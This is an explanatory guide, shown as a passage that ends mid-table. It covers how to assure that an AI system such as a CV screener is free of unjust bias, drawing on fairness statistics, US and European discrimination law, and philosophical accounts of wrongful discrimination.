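# How to show that an AI system is free of unjust bias

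## What it means to assure that a system is free of unjust bias

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to, who needs extra care and who is likely to reoffend. Such a system can disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait, even when its builders did not intend it. Assuring that a system is free of unjust bias means giving other people good grounds to believe that it does not disadvantage people in this way. The work draws on statistics, discrimination law and moral philosophy, and on methods that engineers developed to argue that aircraft and power stations are safe.

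Suppose an employer uses a CV screener, a program that reads job applications and decides which it sends to a recruiter and which it rejects. The applicants belong to two protected groups, A and B. A protected group is people who share a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. The employer wants to know whether the screener treats group B unjustly. Before anyone tests it, the people involved have to agree on what would count as a fault and what kind of claim a test could support.

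### Three senses of bias

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, and people who don't state which standard they mean misunderstand each other. Three senses of "bias" need separate names.

Statistical bias is systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guidance document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 1270), distinguishes it from random error, which may distort any single result but balances out on average. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car whose developers collected all their training data in Pittsburgh. The car learns that city's driving customs, so its behaviour is consistently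 off by the standards of the whole United States, though it may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh. Statistical bias need not wrong anybody, and engineers sometimes add it on purpose, for instance by stopping a model from fitting every quirk of noisy training data so that it performs better on new cases. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2021), a technical report on bias from two international standards bodies, accordingly separates the "desired bias" that a system needs to do its job from "unwanted bias".

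A disparity, or gap, is a measured difference between groups before anyone has judged whether it is unjust. Danks and London cite US labour figures showing that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. They classify such figures as statistical bias relative to the population, but "disparity" is clearer because nobody has estimated anything wrongly. They also suggest that the engineering figure may deserve more suspicion, because workplaces have historically discriminated against women and not against men. Even so, men might face wrongful obstacles in speech pathology. Finding out whether they do requires a moral standard and facts beyond the percentages.

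Unjust bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or affects groups of people that cannot be morally or legally justified. A clear example is a screener that marks down well-qualified applicants because they are over 55. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, acknowledges that "fairness" has no single shared meaning, but reports wide agreement on the core idea that discrimination is wrongful when it fails to respect people's equal moral standing.

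A system can be biased in one of these senses and not the other. Schwartz and colleagues describe the use of past medical costs to predict who will need care. Groups with poor access to health care, including African Americans, have had lower costs than their illnesses would warrant, so the prediction badly understates their needs. A model could forecast costs with no statistical bias and still understate those needs. Conversely, Danks and London describe developers who deliberately introduce statistical bias into a system for allocating health care, training it on data that depart from present facts so that it will not perpetuate an unjust status quo. The two kinds of bias can also occur together. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), an essay in analytic philosophy, connects statistical biases long familiar to machine-learning researchers with morally significant bias.

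A different division concerns where bias comes from. Schwartz and colleagues name three categories:

- Systemic bias arises from the procedures and practices of institutions, and it needs no conscious prejudice, only people following existing rules. If the employer used to recruit from a handful of universities, its hiring records carry that habit into the screener.
- Statistical (or computational) bias arises from unrepresentative samples and from the mathematics of the model. The screener may have learned from very few CVs from group B.
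- Human bias arises from the mental shortcuts of the people who build or use a system. A busy recruiter may stop reading CVs and simply trust the screener's output.

Any of these can cause a gap between A and B. Schwartz and colleagues criticize most remedies for addressing datasets and algorithms while overlooking institutional and human sources of bias. A test of the software alone would miss the recruiter who has stopped reading.

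### Assurance, audit and mitigation

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The grounds must justify the confidence, because good marketing can produce confidence too, and they must support a claim that somebody has stated. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), keeps claims, argument and evidence as the essential concepts. Both editions leave out the assurance of a service that somebody operates and manages continuously. This omission matters for a CV screener that a vendor hosts and updates every few weeks, and it is one reason to include an expiry date in any claim about such a product.

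The UK government's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) observed that people used "audit" for two different activities. In a compliance audit, which derives from the checking of financial accounts, the auditor checks whether an organisation has followed the rules. In a bias audit, the auditor submits inputs to a system and observes the outputs. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) listed both among six techniques, along with risk assessment, impact assessment, conformity assessment and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement), and warned that no single technique is enough. An audit produces findings, but whether they justify confidence depends on what the auditor examined and what the developer claims.

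Burr and Leslie (2021) are more critical of audits in *Ethical Assurance*. They argue that audits and similar checks arrive "a moment too late", long after the choices that matter, and stay outside the process that produced the system. They propose that developers build the argument for a system's fairness while they build the system. Their criticism is a persuasive reason not to rely on audits alone, but audits are still useful as evidence because a late, outside examiner has no design choices of their own to defend.

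Mitigation means correcting unwanted bias. ISO/IEC (2024) lists ways to do this through the data and the training of a model. For example, a developer might give more weight to the underrepresented CVs from group B, or change which features of a CV the model uses. Corrections can also take place outside the software. Danks and London suggest that whoever uses a system's output might compensate for a known fault by not acting on that output alone.

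Suppose an auditor finds that the screener wrongly rejects more qualified people from B than from A, and the vendor retrains it. The audit covered only the old version, and nobody has tested the new one. Before the employer has assurance, somebody still has to test the new version and explain why the results support a stated claim about it.

### Why nobody can show that a system is "free of bias"

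Taken literally, "free of unjust bias" is too strong a claim. Schwartz and colleagues write that "it is not possible to achieve zero risk of bias in an AI system". They do not prove this, but their account of the sources of bias supports it. More representative data reduce the uncertainty in a trained model but do not eliminate it, and labels contain errors. Most human biases are also unconscious, so becoming aware of them does not bring them under control.

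Another obstacle is conceptual, because standards for what counts as unbiased can conflict. Danks and London consider a trait that morally or legally ought to have no influence on a decision but does carry statistical information. If sex helps to predict some measure of job performance, the developer must either violate a norm by using it or accept less accurate predictions by ignoring it. How often this dilemma arises is open to dispute, since a better measure of performance might remove it. Where it does arise, no version of the system is unbiased by every standard, and the developer has to decide which standard should prevail.

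A test that finds no statistically significant gap does not prove that there is none. Suppose an auditor tries the screener on 100 applicants from each group, and it selects 50 from A and 38 from B. By the usual convention, the difference of 12 percentage points is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 2 points in B's favour to about 26 points in A's. The auditor could correctly report "no significant difference", but this should not reassure the employer, because the data are also compatible with a large gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 16 points in A's favour, and the test would detect the gap.

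No one can test every group. Six traits with two values each make 64 combinations, so 1,000 applicants spread evenly across them would leave about 16 people in each. Schwartz and colleagues point out that US disability law often concerns the "screen out" of an individual, who loses an opportunity because a disability lowers their score on an assessment. They add that comparing the average results of groups may not detect this. For example, the screener could select disabled and non-disabled applicants at the same rate and still reject a woman because illness left a two-year gap in her CV.

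Finally, a test result applies only to the setting in which the system was tested. Danks and London use the term "transfer context bias" for the bias that arises when people move a system to a setting it was not designed for, such as from a research hospital to a rural clinic. Similarly, a hiring screener that works equally well across groups for clerical jobs in one city may not do so for nursing jobs in another.

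### The claim that evidence can support

What a developer can hope to show is narrower: for this use, these groups and these harms, the gaps lie within stated margins. The 2019 vocabulary standard gives this bounded claim its form. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, on the uncertainty about that value, on how long the statement applies and on the conditions under which it applies. For the CV screener, with invented figures, it might read:

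> When this employer uses version 3 of the screener to sort applications for clerical posts, its rejection rates for qualified applicants in groups A and B differ by at most 5 percentage points. This claim expires after twelve months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model. The test supporting the claim had at most a 5% chance of passing a system whose true gap was larger than 5 points.

The property is the gap in wrongful rejections. The 5 points are the tolerance margin, the largest gap that the employer will accept, and the employer must set it before seeing any results. Schwartz and colleagues similarly call for a thorough assessment, before release, of whether a system stays "within pre-specified limits". The last sentence of the claim requires an equivalence test, which a system passes only if the data show that the gap is inside the margin, so a tiny sample makes the test harder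 to pass rather than easier.

A claim with so many limits can be true and worthless. A vendor could choose groups for which its product does well, a harm that nobody fears and a margin of 20 points. ISO/IEC/IEEE partly guard against this by requiring an assurance case, the structured argument that sets out a claim with its evidence, to justify the choice of its main claim. The UK government's 2024 guidance gives "Is some bias acceptable?" as a question for product standards to answer. Neither document says how large a gap is acceptable. A gap inside the margin can still be unjust. If the screener rejected qualified people from B because of their surnames, those people would be wronged even if the gap were 4 points, so the statistics need a moral and legal argument beside them.

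### The CV screener in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 500 in A and 300 in B are qualified for the job. Suppose also that somebody knows for certain who is qualified, which is seldom true in practice. The screener selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

A confusion matrix sorts these decisions by whether they were right. A "positive" is a selection, and "true" means that the decision matched the applicant's real qualification. The matrix is the first measure in ISO/IEC's chapter on assessing bias. It can be used to calculate the common fairness metrics, which are formulas that turn a system's results for different groups into comparable numbers.

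| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qualified, selected (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives) | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 400 | 560 |
| All selected | 500 | 380 |
| All rejected | 500 | 620 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
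|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 80% | 63% |

The selection rate depends on the other figures in a simple way:

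selection rate = (base rate × true positive rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The screener selects 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 of group A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 of group B. Its error rates are the same for both groups, so the whole 12-point gap comes from the difference in base rates. Precision is also lower for B for the same reason. Group B contains 700 unqualified applicants, and the screener selects a fifth of them, or 140, along with 240 qualified applicants. Among the selected candidates, one in five from A is unqualified, compared with more than one in three from B.

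Whether this is unjust bias remains open. The vendor will point out that a qualified applicant has the same 80% chance in either group. An applicant from B who does not know how the employer would rate her sees that her group gets through less often. The recruiter sees that selection is less reliable for B and may start to discount everyone in that group. All three read the table correctly, but they care about different rates, which generally cannot all be equal when base rates differ. The table also does not show why only 300 people in B are qualified. People in B may have had worse schooling, the definition of "qualified" may reward experience that the industry long denied them, or the difference may have an innocent explanation.

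The developer therefore starts by asking which differences would be unjust, then lists the harms the screener could cause. The developer then chooses metrics for those harms, checks the labels and the group data, and tests whether the remaining gaps fall inside the margins. To check whether the screener treats like cases unequally, the developer runs paired tests that change only a signal of group membership. Staged trials show what happens once recruiters use the system. Finally, the developer sets out the claim and its evidence so that outsiders can check them.

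## Deciding which differences are unjust

Discrimination law is the natural place to start when judging whether the screener's 12-point gap in selection rates is unjust. Courts have spent half a century separating gaps that employers can justify from gaps that they cannot, and employers must follow the law even if they disagree with it. But the law differs between countries and does not cover some groups, and the US federal government now rejects much of it. A developer therefore also needs a view of what makes discrimination wrong.

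### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate federal statutes cover age and disability.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A vendor commits it by programming the screener to deduct points from members of group B. Direct proof is rare, so courts often follow a sequence from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected while the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and she must prove that the reason is a pretext. She bears the burden of persuading the court throughout. An employer can sometimes defend openly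 treating people differently by sex, religion or national origin as a genuine requirement of the job, but can never use this defence for differences by race.

Disparate impact concerns rules that look neutral and fall harder on one group. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test; both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performance in the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the company lost anyway. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, is hostile to the doctrine but sets out the present procedure clearly:

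1. The applicant must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less impact.

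The burden of proof in discrimination cases has changed over time. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery could not rely on racial imbalance in the workforce alone and had to identify the practice responsible. It also left them the burden of persuading the court that the practice had no business justification. In 1991, Congress moved that burden to employers but kept the requirement to identify a practice. A court may still treat a whole process as a single practice if nobody can separate its elements, an exception that matters for a model that combines thousands of inputs.

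In the screener case, an applicant from B would begin with the gap in selection rates. US regulators have long used a four-fifths rule as a rough screen for such gaps. The vendor would reply that qualified applicants do equally well in both groups. That reply works only if the vendor's idea of "qualified" matches the job, so the dispute soon reaches the second step. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, states the question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

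### The federal retreat from disparate impact

As of early December 2026, disparate impact remains part of Title VII, but the executive branch has largely abandoned it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to enforce laws against practices whose discriminatory effects are often unintended (Insurance Journal, *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Justice Department dropped disparate impact that December from its rules under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Act that covers recipients of federal money, and the Transportation Department followed in June 2026. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule eliminating disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate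 impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

The Office of Legal Counsel made the constitutional argument for limiting disparate-impact liability on 9 June 2026. It argued that nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability have a reason to adjust their decisions by race, and that the Constitution forbids the government to push them into doing so. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city, which lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Court left the constitutional question open. The office concludes that disparate-impact doctrine survives only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under its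 reading, an employer has to show only that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful, while a claimant must prove that the practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that would be equally effective, taking costs into account.

The worry about quotas is serious, and the Supreme Court has raised it too. The office's reading of "necessity" as helpfulness is less convincing. The office argues that Duke Power's segregated jobs made intent likely in *Griggs*, even though the trial court found none. But the Supreme Court did not base its decision on likely intent. It is also hard to see why Congress, in 1991, would have made employers prove a defence that, on the office's reading, almost any of them could meet.

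The National Law Review points out that the opinion is neither a statute nor a court decision and does not change Title VII. The EEOC also had not finished withdrawing its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed them from its hiring regulations.

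An employer who stopped testing for disparate impact because of these changes would take a considerable risk, since private applicants can still sue under Title VII (McGuireWoods, 2025). Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 over its hiring algorithm (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss AI hiring claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

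State law has not changed with federal policy either. Fourteen state attorneys general, in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, maintain that the President and federal agencies cannot rewrite civil rights laws by order or memorandum. The federal housing department has proposed to rescind its disparate-impact rule, but the doctrine in housing rests on a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Inclusive Communities*. A mortgage lender who is not liable under the new credit rule may therefore still face a housing claim, as the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor explains. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the credit rule in federal court on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from an organisation that represents them.

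### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law makes a similar distinction but sets the boundary differently. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait, and a good motive is no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife of the same age did not. The council meant only to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the law set pension age by sex. A screener input that coincides exactly with membership of group B could fall under the same rule even if nobody chose it for that reason.

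Employers generally cannot justify direct discrimination, except for genuine occupational requirements. Unusually, the law also lets them justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.

Indirect discrimination arises when a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, or in the words of Britain's Equality Act 2010, "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Saving money alone is not enough. This test is more demanding than the one the US Justice Department now proposes, since a court can find a useful rule disproportionate if a less harmful one would have achieved the same aim.

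The claimant has to establish facts from which a court could infer discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants failed a promotion test at higher rates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. The EU's Court of Justice had gone further in *Danfoss* (1989), a case about a pay system so opaque that women could not tell how the firm set their wages. Once they showed that women earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A court that follows that reasoning is unlikely to accept a vendor's defence that its model is too complicated to explain.

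### What makes discrimination wrong

The law sets out what an employer must justify, and philosophers have tried to explain why. Three versions of the screener serve as examples. The surname version has learned to mark down surnames common in group B. The career-break version marks down any gap of more than a year, and people in B have more of these gaps because they more often care for relatives. The experience version rewards only relevant experience, but firms in the industry refused for decades to train people from B.

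Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Losses count for more when they fall on people who are already badly off. Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that the basic wrong is a failure of respect in the decision-maker's reasoning. Respecting people means giving their interests full weight and treating them as individuals who shape their own lives. Eidelson allows statistical generalisation, but a decision-maker who relies on it must also give reasonable weight to available evidence of what a person has made of their life.

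Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that drawing a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans them, meaning that someone with power over them treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on its social meaning, not on the intention behind it or whether the people affected feel hurt. A teacher may seat pupils on two sides of a room by the first letter of their surnames, but seating them by race would have a different meaning because of history. Sophia Moreau argues in *Faces of Inequality* (2020) that discrimination can be wrong in several ways. It can subordinate a group, deny people the freedom to make choices without having to treat traits such as race or sex as drawbacks, or deny them a basic good they need to stand as equals in their society.

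The accounts lead to different verdicts on the three versions:

| Account | Surname version | Career-break version | Experience version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrong if applicants lose by it; not if a recruiter reverses every rejection in time | Wrong if losses to carers, who may be badly off already, outweigh the gains to others | The same weighing; innocent motives do not excuse it |
| Disrespect | Wrong if builders or users knew and did not care, even if nobody lost a job | Wrong if the employer ignores the reason for a break when the CV gives it | Not wrong in itself |
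| Demeaning treatment | Wrong where the surnames mark a group with a history of mistreatment | Depends on what the penalty expresses about carers | Probably not demeaning |
| Subordination and lost freedom | Wrong: people must count their own names as a cost | Wrong if people must weigh every year of care against their careers | Wrong if it helps to keep B in a lower position |

The sharpest disagreement is about the experience version, which is also the most common in practice. In this version, the screener may predict performance well, and there may be nobody who thought badly of group B. Hellman has since argued for a separate duty not to compound injustice, which gives an employer some reason not to make an earlier wrong the basis for a new disadvantage. Eidelson's theory provides no such grounds for objecting to a careful employer, though it still allows objections to the consequences.

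Automation exposes a weakness in each account. If the job goes to someone as badly off as the applicant who lost it, simply adding up the harm gives little reason to object to the surname version. An account based on disrespect has to trace it to people, because software can't hold anyone in contempt, and a diligent team may have shown no disrespect. An account based on public humiliation is hard to apply to a score that is kept secret. Moreau's longer list covers more cases but doesn't settle which freedoms people are entitled to at their employer's expense.

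A developer can learn from this dispute without settling it, because the accounts require different evidence. Assessing harm requires finding out what happened to rejected applicants. Assessing disrespect requires records of what the builders knew and which warnings they dismissed. Somebody has to talk to the people affected to find out whether a rule demeans them or makes them hide part of their lives. A team that measures only the gap has implicitly adopted one account, and should at least be aware of that.

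### Choosing the groups

The legal list of the place where the system operates is a minimum. Title VII names five traits and Britain's Equality Act nine. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is much longer. It prohibits discrimination on any ground "such as":

- sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, and genetic features;
- language, religion or belief, political or any other opinion, and membership of a national minority;
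- property, birth, disability, age and sexual orientation.

The words "such as" leave the list open, but the Charter is addressed to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. The directives that govern private employers cover fewer traits. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder said he had lost his job because of his weight. The Court of Justice declined to add obesity as a separate ground, though it accepted that obesity can amount to a disability.

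Some courts have refused to recognise discrimination based on a combination of traits. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), Black women challenged seniority-based lay-offs at a company that had hired almost none of them until a few years earlier. The court would not let them combine race and sex into a single claim, and the company could point to its record with white women and with Black men. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice likewise found no discrimination on age and sexual orientation together where neither ground sufficed alone. These rulings limit liability but are a poor guide to where a screener goes wrong. Testing A and B separately by sex takes little extra work if the sample is large enough.

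Philosophers have suggested useful criteria for groups that are on no legal list, such as carers, people with criminal records or people from poor districts. Lippert-Rasmussen limits discrimination to socially salient groups, those whose membership affects how people treat each other across many settings. Hellman gives special weight to traits with a history of mistreatment or a link to present disadvantage. Carers and people with criminal records would meet one or both of these criteria. A screener may also reject everyone who submits a CV in a file format it cannot read. That fault is worth correcting even if "discrimination" is the wrong name for it, since these applicants would meet neither criterion.

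A workable rule is to set tolerance margins for the listed groups and for any unlisted group that is both disadvantaged and identifiable from the model's inputs, and to monitor other groups through complaints and exploratory analysis. The developer should record which groups have no margin and why. Tests should look for gaps that disadvantage either majority or minority groups. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII gives members of majority groups the same protection against disparate treatment as members of minority groups, and the Office of Legal Counsel would extend the principle to disparate impact.

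### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if an employer's system serves a legitimate purpose, the gap it produces is hard to defend if another workable system would do the job about as well with a smaller gap. Such a system is called a less discriminatory alternative. Economists have turned the search for one into a statistical question.

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, begin with each group's expected error. If every wrong decision counts equally, this is the share of the group about whom the system is wrong. For the screener it is 20% in A (200 of 1,000) and 20% in B. One system beats another if

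error in A is no higher, error in B is no higher, and |error in A − error in B| is no larger,

with at least one of the three strictly better. The frontier is the set of achievable results that nothing beats. A system that lies off it has a less discriminatory alternative, or one that is more accurate at no cost in fairness.

By this definition, the screener is already perfectly fair, because its two error rates are equal, despite its 12-point gap in selection. A new version with error rates of 15% in A and 18% in B would make fewer mistakes about both groups but would not count as better, because it opens a 3-point gap. The shape of the frontier also depends on the inputs. If CVs reveal much more about applicants from A, even the version that is best for B may make more errors about B than about A, and closing the gap can mean making more mistakes about both groups. Removing the protected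 trait from the inputs can make the attainable results strictly worse, according to the theory on which Liu and Molinari build, but disparate-treatment law may still forbid using it.

Liu and Molinari estimate the frontier from a sample and test whether a given system lies on it. Because the set of achievable error pairs is convex, they can describe its whole boundary by how far the set extends in each direction, and calculate how much sampling error affects their estimate of that boundary. They also estimate the distance from the system to the fairest point on the frontier, where accuracy may be lower.

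*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests a narrower claim with fewer restrictions. The analyst can use different measures for fairness and accuracy, and can rule out in advance any system that the employer could not lawfully or practically run. A system is improvable by given amounts if some permitted alternative both raises accuracy for each group and shrinks the gap between groups on the fairness measure by those amounts. The null hypothesis is that no such alternative exists, and it stands unless the data refute it.

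Suppose a search finds version 4 of the screener. It selects 410 of the 500 qualified applicants from group A, along with 70 unqualified ones. From group B, it selects 270 of the 300 qualified applicants and 140 unqualified ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84% in A and to 83% in B. The selection rates are 48% and 41%, so the gap between them falls from 12 points to 7. If those results held for the whole population, version 3 would be improvable by at least 3% in accuracy for each group and 40% in fairness. But version 4 selects 82% of qualified applicants from A and 90% from B, while version 3 selected them at equal rates, so the verdict on version 3 depends on which gap the analyst set out to reduce.

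Auerbach and colleagues split the data to test whether such an improvement is more than luck. The analyst searches for a candidate in one part and compares it with the existing system in the other, resampling the data many times to see how far chance alone could move the result. Because a single split might be lucky, or chosen for its answer, the analyst repeats this with new splits and takes the median p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if there were no improvement. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis of no improvement only if the median is below half the usual threshold, so 2.5% for a 5% test. Auerbach and colleagues prove that combining splits this way leaves less room for manipulation.

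Researchers applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. They found that the hospital could have made the algorithm much fairer without losing accuracy. They could not establish that it could have been made much more accurate without becoming less fair.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search does not prove that no alternative exists. The sample may be too small. If versions 3 and 4 disagree about 15% of applicants, a test set with 200 people from each group leaves a margin of error of about 7.6 points around the 5-point reduction, so the test would probably miss it. The search method may also be poor. Auerbach and colleagues show that their test will detect a real improvement in large samples only if the method for proposing candidates converges on an improvement. Both tests also take the inputs as given,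 so if the only input is CV data, they cannot show that a twenty-minute typing exercise would have predicted performance better and with a smaller gap.

The burden of proof determines who loses when a search for a less discriminatory alternative is inconclusive. An American applicant has to prove that such an alternative exists, so she loses. A European employer has to show that its method was necessary, and a half-hearted search is weak evidence of that. A developer that claims its system is free of unjust bias has the burden of proof, like the European employer, so it should report what it tried, which inputs and how much data it used, and how large an improvement the search could have missed.

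US law limits how employers can search for alternatives. The 1991 Act forbids them to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex, so version 4 must apply the same rule to everyone. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the motive is to alter racial balance. Yet it also regards refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact as a sign of discriminatory intent. An employer could therefore be at fault for either adopting or rejecting version 4. The safest course is to compare candidate versions before anyone has applied for a job, and to choose on documented grounds that include how well each one identifies qualified people.

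### Writing the definition down

These decisions can go into a short statement that the developer completes before testing:

> When [system and version] makes [decision] for [purpose], a difference in [rate] between [groups] among [the people compared] is unjust unless [permitted reasons] account for it and no available alternative would serve the purpose about as well with a smaller difference. Using [forbidden reasons] is unjust whatever the size of the difference.

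For the screener, it might read:

> Version 3 sorts applications for clerical posts. If it rejects applicants from groups A and B who meet the published requirements at different rates, the difference is unjust unless differences in tested typing or software skills explain it and no available alternative would fill the posts about as well with a smaller difference. Using surnames, or career breaks spent caring for relatives, is unjust whatever the size of the difference.

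The phrase "among applicants who meet the published requirements" matters most, because it hides the 12-point gap. An employer who suspects that the requirements reward experience long denied to group B should add a second statement that compares all applicants, and defend the requirements there.

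## Listing the harms to test for

The written definition covers only one decision and one rate. But a screener can hurt people without rejecting them, and a rejection can do damage that doesn't show up in any single employer's figures. So before choosing metrics, the developer lists the harms the system could cause and decides how to test for each. Researchers have compiled catalogues of harms that help, but most are incomplete, and many mix harms with causes.

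### Kinds of harm

Machine-learning researchers usually start from the distinction between allocative and representational harms, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues drew in 2017. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from certain people, such as a job, a loan or medical treatment. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes people, demeans them or ignores their existence. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, observe that allocative harm gets more attention because people can measure it and more readily recognise it as harmful.

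The two can occur together. The first version of that paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of a search engine that showed adverts about criminal records more often beside African American names. If the adverts led a lender to turn down Black applicants, that would be an allocative harm. Even if no lender saw them, they would spread a racial stereotype.

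Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms in them into five types. They divide one type, allocative harm, into lost opportunities and economic losses. Another, representational harm, has six sub-types: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, alienating it, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and presenting social categories as fixed by nature. A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women is an example of stereotyping.

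Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. Shelby and colleagues cite speech recognisers with word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Some users change the way they talk so that the system recognises their words, which is extra work that others don't have to do. In a recorded job interview, the same fault could lose a candidate the job, which would also be an allocative harm.

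Interpersonal harms affect people's relations with each other and with institutions. They include loss of control, invasion of privacy, damage to health, and violence or harassment that technology makes easier, such as when a man uses a car's app to follow his former partner. Societal harms build up across many uses of many systems. Examples are misinformation, pollution, greater economic inequality, and damage to cultures and democratic institutions.

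The last two types, interpersonal and societal harms, are more loosely defined than the others. Shelby and colleagues built them from 66 and 68 codes, compared with 10 to 14 for each of the first three. Many of the harms in these two types also have nothing to do with unjust bias. The screener's electricity use, for example, is a legitimate concern, but it belongs on this list only if the resulting harm falls unfairly on a protected group.

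### Keeping causes off the list

Suresh and Guttag catalogue the causes of harm, and show that two systems can fail the same group for different reasons and need different repairs. In their example, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague finds that his model for hiring laboratory technicians rarely rates women as suitable. He collects more women's CVs too, but his model doesn't improve, because it learned from people's prejudiced ratings of past candidates and the added ratings repeat the same prejudice.

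The first version of their paper named six sources of harm. The final version, from 2021, has seven:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example in the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect an unjust world | Firms refused to train people from B, whose CVs now show less experience |
| Representation bias | The data include too few examples of some people | The vendor had few CVs from B |
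| Measurement bias | An input or label is a poor stand-in for what matters | Recruiters' old ratings stand in for ability |
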